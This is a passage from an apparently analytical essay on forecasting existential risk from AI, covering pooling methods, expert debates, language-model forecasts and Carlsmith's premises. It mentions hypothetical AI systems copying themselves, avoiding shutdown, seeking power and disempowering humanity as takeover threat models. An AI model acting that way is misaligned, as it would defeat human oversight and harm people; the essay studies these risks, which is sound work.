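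Distant questions also give forecasters little reason to try hard, so the tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. If everyone expects the others to work carefully towards the truth, the best way to predict their forecasts is to work carefully towards it too. In tests on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, the method produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it relies on extra effort bringing people closer to the truth, and on forecasters having no easier way to guess what others will say. Since the tournament published its medians, participants in a future one could start from those.

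### Combining several people's forecasts

Suppose three forecasters give 1%, 10% and 50%. The mean of these forecasts is about 20% and the median is 10%. A third method, the geometric mean of odds, converts each forecast to odds, multiplies them, takes the cube root (because there are three forecasts) and converts the result back to a probability. The odds here are 1/99, 1/9 and 1. Their product is 1/891, whose cube root is about 1/9.6, and odds of 1 to 9.6 are a probability of 9.4%.

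| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10%, 50% | 20% | 10% | 9.4% |
| 0.0001%, 10%, 50% | 20% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 1%, 10%, 99% | 37% | 10% | 32% |

The mean barely changes if the lowest forecaster says one in a million instead of 1%, while the geometric mean of odds falls by a factor of about 20. The median stays the same however extreme the highest and lowest forecasts are. The right choice depends on why the forecasters disagree. If one of them has the correct probability and nobody knows which, the mean is right, because each figure has a one-third chance of being correct. If they are all making rough estimates of the same thing, and their errors are more even on the scale of odds, the geometric mean is easier to justify. In the discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*, its author called the geometric mean a sound default but accepted that there is a reasonable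 argument for simple means.

A single answer of exactly zero makes the geometric mean zero, regardless of the other forecasts. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the 2022 tournament, left out the zeros. Superforecasters gave at least two-thirds of them on each of the four questions it examined, so excluding these answers removes some of the most optimistic forecasters and raises the pooled risk estimate. There is also no pooling formula that can remove an error shared by all the forecasters.

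### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

If forecasters disagree because they haven't understood one another, a long and careful discussion should bring them closer. The institute tested this after the tournament in a smaller debate, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It took place in April and May 2023, with 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and the other two domain experts. The worried participants were experts recommended by Open Philanthropy staff and other effective altruists.

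Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31. Their main task was to find cruxes, which were questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100 as much as possible.

The median sceptic's estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12% during the project, while the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The ratio between the two medians fell from 250 to about 170, and many participants didn't attribute their changes to the project's arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle to agreement.

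One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. Sceptics unconvinced by the theoretical arguments would take a real demonstration seriously, and the worried group would become somewhat less worried if years passed without one. But even the best cruxes would close very little of the gap between the two groups. This is not very surprising, because if both sides agreed that a single question would settle most of their dispute, and agreed on its likely answer, they would already be much closer together.

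The two groups' best cruxes were mostly different. The worried participants' were about alignment and research on it, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress were weak cruxes, though they get a lot of attention in public arguments. One highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds, so some of the disagreement may be social.

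The two groups largely agreed about whether powerful AI would arrive. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The sceptics' median date was 2450, and the worried group's was 2045. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from cases where a more intelligent species arrived and less intelligent ones died out, as many large mammals did after humans reached new continents. The groups were using different reference classes, and after eight weeks of discussion they still didn't agree on which to use.

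The worried group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. A commenter on the project's summary suggests that this may be because of the position they had to defend, since anyone predicting a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the historical record. That explanation seems plausible, but it doesn't make such arguments more reliable.

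### How wording changes the answers

The wording of a question can affect people's estimates even more than the arguments do. A Forecasting Research Institute employee said that the tournament's organisers had thought a lot about framing, but were surprised by how much lower the public's estimates of extinction risk were when people answered in odds rather than percentages. The odds version also gave examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning, which may have lowered the estimates.

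Experts can also make mistakes with probabilities. In 2025 the institute gave its expert panel three scenarios, describing slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. It asked what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% probability of rapid progress.

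Those are different quantities. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance. She expects 80% of the panel to choose that scenario if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't, because people will disagree about how fast progress was. Her best answer is then 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 15% = 21.5%, more than double the probability she gives the scenario. Some panel members may have reasoned this way, while others probably just gave their own probability, so nobody can tell what the 23% measures.

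The institute had a good reason for the odd wording, because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came closest, but the institute can count votes and score forecasts against them. After readers on the Effective Altruism Forum explained the problem, it corrected the report and the announcement. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the report now describes the 23% as the share of panel members whom the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario.

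Critics also complained that the experts had to choose one of the three scenarios, so anyone expecting less than slow progress still had to pick "slow". The institute agreed to make clear that experts should choose the best match. The mix-up doesn't affect the panel's 2026 catastrophe forecasts, since they assume a scenario instead of estimating its probability. But a reader can't use the 23% as the weight for combining the slow and rapid figures into one total.

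### Forecasts by language models

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing catastrophe forecasts made by AI. According to its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), four leading language models answer the same questions every week. Each model searches the web, reads sources, and gives a probability with a short explanation, and AIRO takes the median. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the first results, for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, alongside the expert panel's answers to a similar question.

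| Forecaster | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRO (September 2026) | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Expert panel (May–June 2026) | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

The models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 7.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The median was 6%, so the other two forecasts must both have been between 4.5% and 7.5%, which makes Opus 5 the outlier. AIRO also includes estimates of how the risk would change if AI improved faster than expected. The models' estimates for 2030 rose by a median factor of 1.42 when they assumed strong progress over the following six months, defined as the 75th percentile of each model's own forecast.

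The case for taking these numbers seriously relies on results from short-range questions. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of AI forecasters, uses questions generated from data such as share prices and questions taken from prediction platforms. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on the platform questions.

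Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and that the superforecasters had worked largely alone, with little chance to update. It also noted that an earlier model's forecasts had correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, so the model may have mostly copied them. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but Dominus's *The Copier Line* (2026) supports the last point. It found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had demonstrably beaten the market prices, after allowing for the number of comparisons. The 527 include the superforecasters' median, so the finding doesn't show that people forecast better than models.

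AI also nearly matched fresh human forecasts in Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), where ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out luck. The gap had been about 20 points a year earlier. So AI is now roughly as good as some of the best human forecasters on short-range questions.

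AIRO requires much harder forecasts. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that when the institute tested conditional forecasts about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters, which is a reason for caution about the factor of 1.42. To study forecasts about cause and effect, the institute is using a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. AI forecasters also share humans' weakness at forecasting AI progress. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, that year, but AI solved one in September.

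The four models' estimates are also not independent. Two of the models come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, they were probably trained on much of the same text, and they can look up what people have already predicted. AIRO's estimates of 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100 are close to the 5% and 12% that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament. That could be a coincidence, or the models could be repeating a well-known published answer.

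The dashboard may be more useful for tracking changes, since the models can answer the same question every week. A sudden rise after a serious incident would at least suggest that the incident is worth examining. But AIRO uses the highest-scoring eligible models, so its line-up will change as companies release new ones. With individual forecasts as far apart as 1.5% and 7.5%, replacing a model could move the median even in a week with no relevant news.

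## Whether splitting an argument into steps distorts the total

Carlsmith's 5% is the product of six probabilities, and some critics who find it too low object to the multiplication as well as the individual estimates. In reviews of his report, Soares and Kokotajlo worried about the multiple-stage fallacy, and Lifland complained that dividing up the risk this way tends to produce low answers.

The main example in Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is the race for the 2016 Republican presidential nomination. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win it, gave each a 50% chance, and put the total at 2%. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had got through four of them. At 50% each, the remaining two would have left him with a 25% chance, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Trump won the nomination, and Silver later admitted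 that "we basically got the Republican race wrong", as quoted in Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*.

One upset can't show that 2% was a bad forecast, but the gap between Silver's 25% and the markets' 74% is stronger evidence. Bettors had learned a lot from Trump's four wins about his chances in the last two stages, and Silver's original numbers didn't allow for that.

Yudkowsky thinks forecasts like this usually combine three mistakes. People judge the later stages without really assuming the earlier ones have happened, they avoid giving very high probabilities, and they overlook other ways of reaching the same outcome. He didn't think the last mistake mattered much in Silver's case. Each mistake makes the total too low, but they have different remedies.

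### Premises that share a cause

Suppose an argument has three premises, and all of them depend on something nobody knows yet, such as how competently people will handle AI. In half of the possible worlds each premise has a 90% chance of being true, and in the other half each has a 10% chance. Each premise then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the three together gives 12.5%. But the chance that all three are true is 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 36.5%, almost three times as high.

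Splitting the argument into steps doesn't distort the total here if the forecaster makes each probability conditional on the earlier premises being true. The first premise has a 50% chance. If it is true, this is probably one of the worlds where the premises tend to be true, so the second has an 82% chance. If both are true, the third has an 89% chance. Multiplying 0.5, 0.82 and 0.89 by the chain rule gives 36.5% again.

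If Trump's six stages had worked in the same way, he would have started with a 27% chance of the nomination instead of 2%. After four wins, his chance of getting through the last two would have been 81%, close to what the markets gave him.

Yudkowsky thinks that even people who know the rule don't adjust enough, because imagining a surprise changes their beliefs less than living through one. He also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, will work. Kaufman had multiplied probabilities for a long list of things that could go wrong. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post pointed out that Kaufman's figures gave only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did, that might be because cryonics had become big and successful, which would also make someone more likely to develop the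 technology for revival. Such connections are very hard to track through about thirty steps.

Other commenters objected that Yudkowsky hadn't shown where Kaufman went wrong. They disliked the word "fallacy" because it lets people dismiss an estimate for having several stages without finding a mistake in it. That complaint is fair, and it applies to criticism of Carlsmith's argument too. A critic who thinks he failed to condition properly ought to say which premise should have a higher probability and why.

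Premise 5 is a good candidate, because it assumes that something fairly surprising has already happened. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that companies and governments will handle AI badly. She gives misaligned AI a 40% chance of doing a trillion dollars of damage if they do and a 2.5% chance if they don't. That makes 10% overall, about what the superforecasters' scores imply. Given that damage, the chance that people are handling AI badly rises to 80%. Suppose disempowerment would then follow 20% of the time if they are handling it badly and 1% of the time if they aren't. Premise 5 should get 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 1%, or about 16%. If she forgot to revise her estimate that people are handling AI badly, she would say about 5%.

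The superforecasters also said 5%, but I chose these inputs to illustrate the mistake, so they aren't evidence that anybody made it. The damage might also frighten people into behaving better, which would lower the probability of premise 5.

The invited reviewers' scores suggest that a general outlook influences each person's answers. Among the nine who scored every premise, the same four gave the highest probabilities to premise 3 (alignment) and premise 5 (disempowerment), and the same three gave the lowest to both. Some of this may be reasonable, since a person can have good grounds for thinking that AI systems will be hard to control both before and after they do damage. But if a reviewer's optimism about premise 3 simply carries over to premise 5, as Thorstad's may have, the product is too low.

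### Reluctance to give high probabilities

Even with perfect conditioning, small differences in how boldly people score each step grow quickly as the steps multiply.

| Probability of each step | Three steps | Six steps | Twelve steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| 80% | 51% | 26% | 7% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 28% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 54% |

Few people could explain why a premise about AI in 2070 deserves 90% rather than 80%, but using the higher number for each of six premises roughly doubles the total. Someone who thinks it arrogant to go above 80% on any question can never get above 26% for a six-step argument, however good the evidence is. Yudkowsky guessed that the markets were giving Trump about 90% and then 80% for his last two stages, and remarked on how overconfident those numbers would have sounded without a market to support them.

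One commenter replied that people are generally too confident, so excessive caution was the wrong thing to worry about. But the two problems can occur together. A forecaster who is too cautious to give any of twelve steps a high probability will end up with a total near zero, which is a very confident prediction that the outcome won't happen.

Experiments give some support to the idea that people's probability estimates lean towards the middle. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) report five studies of how people spread probability over a list of possible outcomes. Participants leaned towards giving each outcome an equal share, so their answers depended partly on how the experimenters had divided up the possibilities. People who knew more about the subject showed less of this bias, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed some.

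Suppose a person knows nothing about AI and always divides her belief equally among the possible answers. The probability she gives to an AI catastrophe will depend on how the question is split, even though she knows equally little each time. If an interviewer asks her only whether AI will cause a catastrophe, she says 50%. If he lists seven outcomes, which are the argument failing at each of Carlsmith's six premises and the catastrophe itself, she gives the catastrophe one-seventh, or 14%. If he asks about the premises one at a time, she gives each 50%, and her answers multiply to 1.6%. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, makes a related argument about models in which several layers of protection stand between people and disaster. He thinks that someone with no idea how the layers will perform should put the chance of disaster higher than it first appears, because of how the layers are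 related.

Real forecasters know more than this, so the effect on them should be smaller. It is probably greatest for premises like the fifth, where there is little evidence to move anyone away from 50%. But it doesn't always lower the total. A person whose evidence justified 5% for disempowerment but who drifted towards 50% because the question was unfamiliar would overestimate the risk.

In the discussion under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a critic pointed out that Carlsmith's total of 5% means being 95% sure that there will be no such disaster by 2070, which struck the critic as very confident. Carlsmith took this seriously and was open to 5% being too low, but he didn't think the argument was forceful on its own, since it isn't specific to AI. The critic had already conceded that someone can study a question for years and end up 95% sure that the answer is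 no, if enough unlikely things would all have to happen for it to be yes.

### Other routes, and the opposite mistake

Multiplying the premises' probabilities leaves out catastrophes in which a premise is false, but Carlsmith thinks this makes only a moderate difference to his own estimate. Almost any catastrophe from power-seeking AI would involve high-impact failures, disempowerment and a terrible outcome, so premises 4 to 6 would be true anyway. Premise 1 claims fairly little, so it would probably be true as well. That leaves cases where the incentives premise or the alignment premise is false, and he doubts that these make up more than about half of the risk. If they made up half, his total would double to 10%. He suggests adding a percentage point or two, which implies that they make up between a sixth and about 30%.

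A wider definition of catastrophe brings in many more routes. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) consider misaligned systems, deliberate misuse, failures inside organisations, and competition that leads to unsafe deployment. They reject a single formula that multiplies factors such as capability, autonomy and access, because these factors matter to different degrees on different routes. For instance, a person can do severe harm with a system that has very little autonomy. The paper doesn't estimate probabilities, but its approach suggests splitting the argument first into routes and then into the steps of each one.

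Adding up routes can lead to the opposite mistake. Suppose there are four independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 10% chance. The chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. If a forecaster overestimates each route at 20%, the total rises to 59%. Shared causes also matter here, but they lower the total. If the four 10% routes all depended on one failure of government, so that either all of them led to catastrophe or none did, the total would be 10%. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that anyone assessing the overall risk has to look for such shared weaknesses.

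People seem prone to this mistake. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) asked students to estimate the probability that a randomly chosen death had various causes. The average estimate for natural causes was 58%. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages added to 73%. When the experimenters divided natural causes into seven categories, the averages added to 127%, which is impossible. Spelling out the ways a thing can happen makes it seem more likely, so a long list of possible AI disasters may raise people's estimates by more than the new information justifies.

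Soares's list of ten conditions for survival is open to the same criticism he makes of Carlsmith. The list is a multi-stage argument for survival, so someone reluctant to assign high probabilities to the conditions would underestimate the chance of survival and overestimate the chance of catastrophe.

Leaving an argument whole is also risky because, as Carlsmith noted, it can hide how many things have to happen. A forecaster in the discussion of Carlsmith's draft report agreed that good forecasters often break questions down, though the longest chain he could remember using had four steps. In his experience of geopolitical questions, people tend to overestimate the chance that something dramatic will happen and react too strongly to early signs, such as a clash that might lead to a war. Working through the steps usually lowered the estimate, which he thought made it more accurate. A commenter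 on Yudkowsky's post also recalled that the top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's forecasting research programme, had used the method all the time.

That experience is the best evidence for splitting, but it comes from short-range questions, where the forecasters found out whether their corrections had helped. We can't tell whether people's unaided guesses about AI takeover are too high, as they often are about wars, or too low.

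### Products compared with stated totals

If splitting an argument into steps distorts the answer, the product of a person's scores for the premises should differ from the total they give when they think about the whole question directly. For eight of the nine reviewers who scored every premise, the two figures match to within a percentage point. Lifland thought the method was biased, but he still put the overall risk at 30%, which is the product of his six scores. Most of the reviewers probably calculated the total from their scores, so the match is a poor test of distortion and doesn't show that either number is right.

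Kokotajlo is the exception. His premise probabilities multiply to 44%, but he put the total at 65%. Other routes to catastrophe are unlikely to explain the whole 21-point difference. If premises 4 to 6 hold in nearly every catastrophe, as Carlsmith argued, the other routes are those where APS systems are feasible but the incentives or alignment premise is false. Kokotajlo's scores imply a probability of only 25% for such cases, so about 86% of them would have to end in catastrophe to account for the difference. He may have been counting disasters outside Carlsmith's definitions, but it seems more likely that he distrusted the product and gave more weight to his overall judgement.

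The superforecasters' combined scores multiply to 0.2%, while their combined total was 1%. A gap like this can appear in either direction even if each forecaster is consistent. Suppose Ann gives the two premises of an argument 90% and 10%, Ben gives them 10% and 90%, and Cara gives 20% to both. Their totals are 9%, 9% and 4%, with a median of 9%. The median for each premise is 20%, and multiplying those gives 4%. If Cara had given 60% to both, the medians would have multiplied to 36%, while the median total would still have been 9%.

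According to Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the superforecasters first worked alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform, where others joined in, and updated their forecasts in May 2023. For each question, Good Judgment took the median of everyone's last forecast, so the median forecaster on alignment may not have been the median forecaster on disempowerment. The 1% is therefore a better summary of what the group believed about the whole argument, and the 0.2% may not match any individual's view.

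The survey also explained the multiple-stage fallacy to the superforecasters and included a new question on whether the product of their scores differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. This is a sensible precaution, and easy enough to include in every survey of this kind. A better test would ask one group for the total probability and a separate group for the probabilities of the premises, so that nobody could adjust one to fit the other.

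### Bates's model of uncertain premises

So far each premise has had a single probability. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates, who posts as Froolow, argued that forecasters should also account for their uncertainty about each probability, and that doing so makes a low risk look more likely.

He surveyed 42 readers of forums where people discuss AI risk, using a version of Carlsmith's questions that left out the date. Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7%. He then created 5,000 artificial forecasts by picking a random person's answer to the first question, a random person's answer to the second, and so on. About half of these forecasts were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. He summarised them with the geometric mean of odds, which gave 1.6%.

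The results are lopsided because one low probability makes the product small, and later premises can't raise it, since each multiplies the total by at most 1. Suppose the right probability for each of six premises is equally likely to be 30% or 90%. The average is 60%, and multiplying six of those gives 4.7%. The most common split, three premises at 30% and three at 90%, gives only 2.0%. About two-thirds of all combinations give less than 4.7%, and the rest go as high as 53%.

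The average of all those combinations is still exactly 4.7%. If the premises are independent, this kind of uncertainty spreads out the possible answers without lowering their mean. Bates got a much lower figure partly because he averaged differently.

Critics in the discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk* thought the geometric mean of odds was the wrong average for someone deciding what to bet. Suppose there is an even chance that the probability of winning a game is 1% and an even chance that it is 49%. The overall chance of winning is 25%, so the game is worth playing if a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20. The geometric mean of odds gives 9%, so a person relying on it would turn down a good bet. Another critic noted that Bates's simulations put a 7.6% chance on the risk being above 35%. That alone contributes 2.7 percentage points to the ordinary mean, already more than 1.6%. The ordinary mean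 of his simulations was 9.65%.

Mixing answers from different people can also lower the average estimate. Suppose one person gives all six premises 10% and another gives all six 99%. Their totals are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If we pick each answer at random from one or the other, most of the artificial forecasts combine answers from both, and the average drops to 2.6%. Mixing ignores that a person who is right about one premise is more likely to be right about the next. When Bates kept each respondent's answers together, the ordinary mean rose from about 9.6% to 17.3% and the geometric mean of odds from 1.6% to 2.3%.

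Bates accepted that correlation was the most serious weakness of his method, but he cared more about the spread of possible risks than about any single average. In one reply, he gave the example of a neighbourhood where a bad electrician wired some of the houses. Those houses have a 50% chance of catching fire each year, and the rest have a 1% chance. An owner who knows only the average will buy expensive insurance, but would do better to find out who wired the house. This is a good reason to investigate which premises could turn out to be very unlikely, and Bates's results suggested starting with whether people could contain an AI that tried to take power.

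If a decision requires a single number, the survey supports one between about 10% and 17%, not 1.6%. The respondents chose to read and answer a survey about AI risk, so even that range mostly reflects what one community thought in 2022.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A forecaster can multiply correctly and still have a bad argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how much this matters when the answer is extreme. If X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument is sound, then

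P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. The report looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. If it does contain one, she puts the chance of disaster at one in a thousand. The second half of the formula is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure, so the first half adds almost nothing to the total.

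Serious flaws are more common than one in a billion. In one model, between 0.1% and 1% of papers in medical journals would be retracted under close scrutiny, and not every flawed paper gets retracted. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

Ord and colleagues also looked at physicists' safety case for a particle accelerator at Brookhaven. The physicists had estimated a risk below two in a billion per year that the machine would destroy the Earth by creating a dangerous form of matter. Their argument took about 30 steps. A one in ten thousand chance of an error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that the argument was flawed, which is over a million times the risk they calculated. The accelerator had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found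 a flaw. The physicists had counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but any observers would find that the Earth had survived, however high the risk was. The corrected estimate was even lower, though nobody could have known that beforehand.

This correction would raise Thorstad's total of about one in five million. If there is a 1% chance that his reasons for doubting power-seeking are badly mistaken, and the risk in that case is Carlsmith's 5%, then the overall risk is at least one in 2,000, more than 2,000 times his figure. Ord and colleagues point out that the same reasoning applies to extremely high estimates. Yampolskiy's 99.99% falls to 96% if there is a 5% chance that his argument fails and the risk in that case is 20%.

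Allowing for the chance that an argument is flawed changes a middling estimate only slightly. If Carlsmith's argument has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 20% in that case, his total rises from 5% to 6.5%. If the risk would instead be 2%, his total falls to 4.7%. His 5% already allows for some of these doubts.

The hardest number to choose is the risk if the argument is flawed, as Ord and colleagues admit. They discuss the worry that their method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answer that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil to the disaster, so not dropping it seems just as dangerous. AI is different because there are detailed, disputed accounts of how it could cause a catastrophe, and many informed people find them convincing. A sceptic could set the risk if the argument is flawed below 5%, but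 getting back to one in five million would require setting it at about one in 50,000 or less, and giving a separate reason for that figure.

Independent arguments can supply such reasons. If two arguments for safety each have a 10% chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1%. A later safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider combined arguments this way. It argued that any black holes the machine produced would evaporate, that stable ones would probably keep an electric charge, and that even stable, neutral ones would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. A sceptic about AI risk would need similarly independent arguments for safety. Doubts about whether AI will seek power are fairly independent of evidence that people could stop it if it did, so together they could support a much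 lower estimate than either could alone.

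## Whether the usefulness of AI agents makes the incentives premise near certain

Companies now compete to sell AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision, such as fixing a program or booking a trip. Carlsmith gave the incentives premise 80% in 2021, when hardly any such products existed, and the median reviewer agreed with him. Today's agents are good evidence for a higher figure, probably about 95%. But even certainty about this premise would raise his overall estimate only from 5.1% to 6.4%, and much of the evidence people cite for it supports a different claim.

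### Three claims about incentives

When people say that companies have strong incentives to build advanced AI, they could mean any of these:

- Companies have strong incentives to build AI that is very good at valuable tasks, whatever its design.
- They have strong incentives to build AI that makes plans and understands how power works.
- They have strong incentives to deploy AI that might be misaligned.

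The incentives premise is about planning and power. Carlsmith assumes that people will want to automate research, engineering and strategy, and asks whether they will use APS systems to do it. Enormous demand for AI is therefore only weak evidence for the premise. Companies can also make money from software that translates documents or classifies proteins, and neither task seems to require planning.

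Premises 3 and 4 cover whether anyone would deploy misaligned AI. A company that can't stop its cleaning robots from killing a customer's cat will struggle to sell them. Rivalry between developers could still push them to take risks, but a forecaster can be certain that planners are useful without knowing how careful developers will be.

The premise also covers cases like Carlsmith's flammable tables. A company that only wants good bookkeeping has an incentive to build an APS system if training one is the cheapest way to get it, even if nobody there wants a bookkeeper that understands power.

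### Why Carlsmith expected planners

Carlsmith relied most on usefulness. Planning is a very general way of getting a particular result, especially in unfamiliar situations with little room for trial and error. Selling a product, running an experiment and winning an election all require predicting the results of different actions and choosing a good one. Strategic awareness helps because most of this work involves other people. An AI that negotiates for a company has to know what the other side wants and what each side could do if the talks failed.

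Planning can help even when an AI only gives advice. A system that forecasts elections might do better if it planned which data to collect and which lines of reasoning to follow.

The methods available to developers could also produce APS systems for tasks that don't need them. Many useful jobs have little training data, so the most efficient approach may be to train a general system that learns quickly and then adapt it to each job. The easiest such systems to train might be ones that can plan and have a broad understanding of the world. Developers also train their models on huge amounts of internet text, which makes it hard to keep them ignorant of money, politics or the fact that they can be switched off.

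Planning might also appear without anyone intending it. A developer who trains a network hard enough to predict text might end up with one that plans internally, and might not be able to tell. Several simple systems could also start to act like a planner once someone connects them. Carlsmith gave these possibilities less weight. He wrote that it would be "a substantial source of comfort" if APS systems had no special usefulness.

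### The case for specialised tools

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, described the main alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that AI could develop as a growing range of services, each with a limited task. People could automate almost everything this way, including AI research, without building one general agent that pursues long-term goals of its own.

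There are good reasons to take such a future seriously. Specialised products are often better at their jobs. Carlsmith gives the example of the iPhone, whose camera and flashlight are worse than the best separate ones. A specialised system may also have less need to plan or understand the wider world. Buyers who worry that a sophisticated planner could be dangerous, or who think it might deserve moral consideration, have a reason to choose something else.

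Most people still carry the phone, because one device is more convenient than several. Similarly, an assistant that handles email, scheduling and travel saves its owner from coordinating three separate ones. Carlsmith also points out that many of Drexler's arguments are about agents that improve themselves or have unlimited goals. The incentives premise requires neither, since an APS system can plan for a single task and then stop.

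Combining tools can also produce a planner. Suppose a company wants to automate its chief executive's strategic planning. One system proposes plans, a second predicts what each would earn, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would call it legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. No single system has the goal of making the company rich, but together they choose and carry out plans for doing so. If the combination is capable enough, it is an APS system. Human staff could keep one of the jobs, such as judging the ethics, as a useful check, but they would be the slowest part of the process, so the company would have a reason to replace them.

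So Drexler's picture counts against the premise only if the tools don't form a planner when combined. Carlsmith thought this was possible, partly because people have a poor record of predicting which abilities an AI will need for a task, and tend to assume it will need the ones humans use. In 2021 it was unclear whether the systems that wrote complicated code or played the strategy game StarCraft planned at all, though someone might have expected both tasks to take high-level planning. Self-driving cars managed with little understanding of what was going on around them.

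Four of the invited reviewers gave the premise 50% or less, and some of their doubts were about definitions. Thorstad, at 20%, wanted a more precise account of what agentic planning is and how much a system must understand to be strategically aware. The second anonymous reviewer, at 50%, also had doubts about the definition of an APS system. A reader who adopts a strict definition in response has to use it for premise 1 as well, where it makes it harder to build a system that qualifies as APS.

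The first anonymous reviewer, also at 50%, thought demand for machine learning might slow down. Neel Nanda gave 50% too, but his main criticisms were about other parts of the argument. Thorstad's 2026 paper doesn't help explain his 20%, because it is about whether AI would seek power, not whether people would want to build planners.

In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the 21 superforecasters who scored the premises separately initially gave the incentives premise probabilities from 20% to 100%, with a median of 85%. By the final round, the median was 90%.

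### Why tools might give way to agents

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that buyers would want agents rather than tools. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, Branwen says people who use Google Maps would rather arrive without driving than get good directions. An agent also saves the time a person would spend reading advice and deciding whether to follow it. Branwen thinks agents can be better at learning and reasoning too, because they can choose which data to study and which calculations are worth the computing time.

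Branwen accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents, but writes that "the pressure will always be there".

Branwen's argument is a strong one for autonomy and a weaker one for strategic awareness. A self-driving car does exactly what his traveller wants. Carlsmith counts some self-driving cars as planners, but he doesn't think they understand enough about the world to be strategically aware. If most of the economy could run on systems like that, customers would get the results they want and the incentives premise would still be false. Branwen's argument has to be combined with the points about negotiating with people and training on internet text to explain why agents would also understand power.

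Another argument for near certainty compares APS systems with earlier inventions. On this argument, people in 1950 should have been more than 90% sure that computers would be useful to armies, even though nobody could have listed all the uses. But that is much easier to say in hindsight, and the inventions that come to mind are the ones that succeeded. Quantum computers will probably be useful for something too, but they may remain a niche product.

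### What companies had built by late 2026

For a while, language models seemed to support the sceptics. *LLMs as a planning overhang* observed that they were getting better at planning and forecasting, but that the leading ones didn't seem to have goals. They were mostly imitating what a helpful person on the internet would say. So a system that could plan didn't necessarily use that ability to pursue goals.

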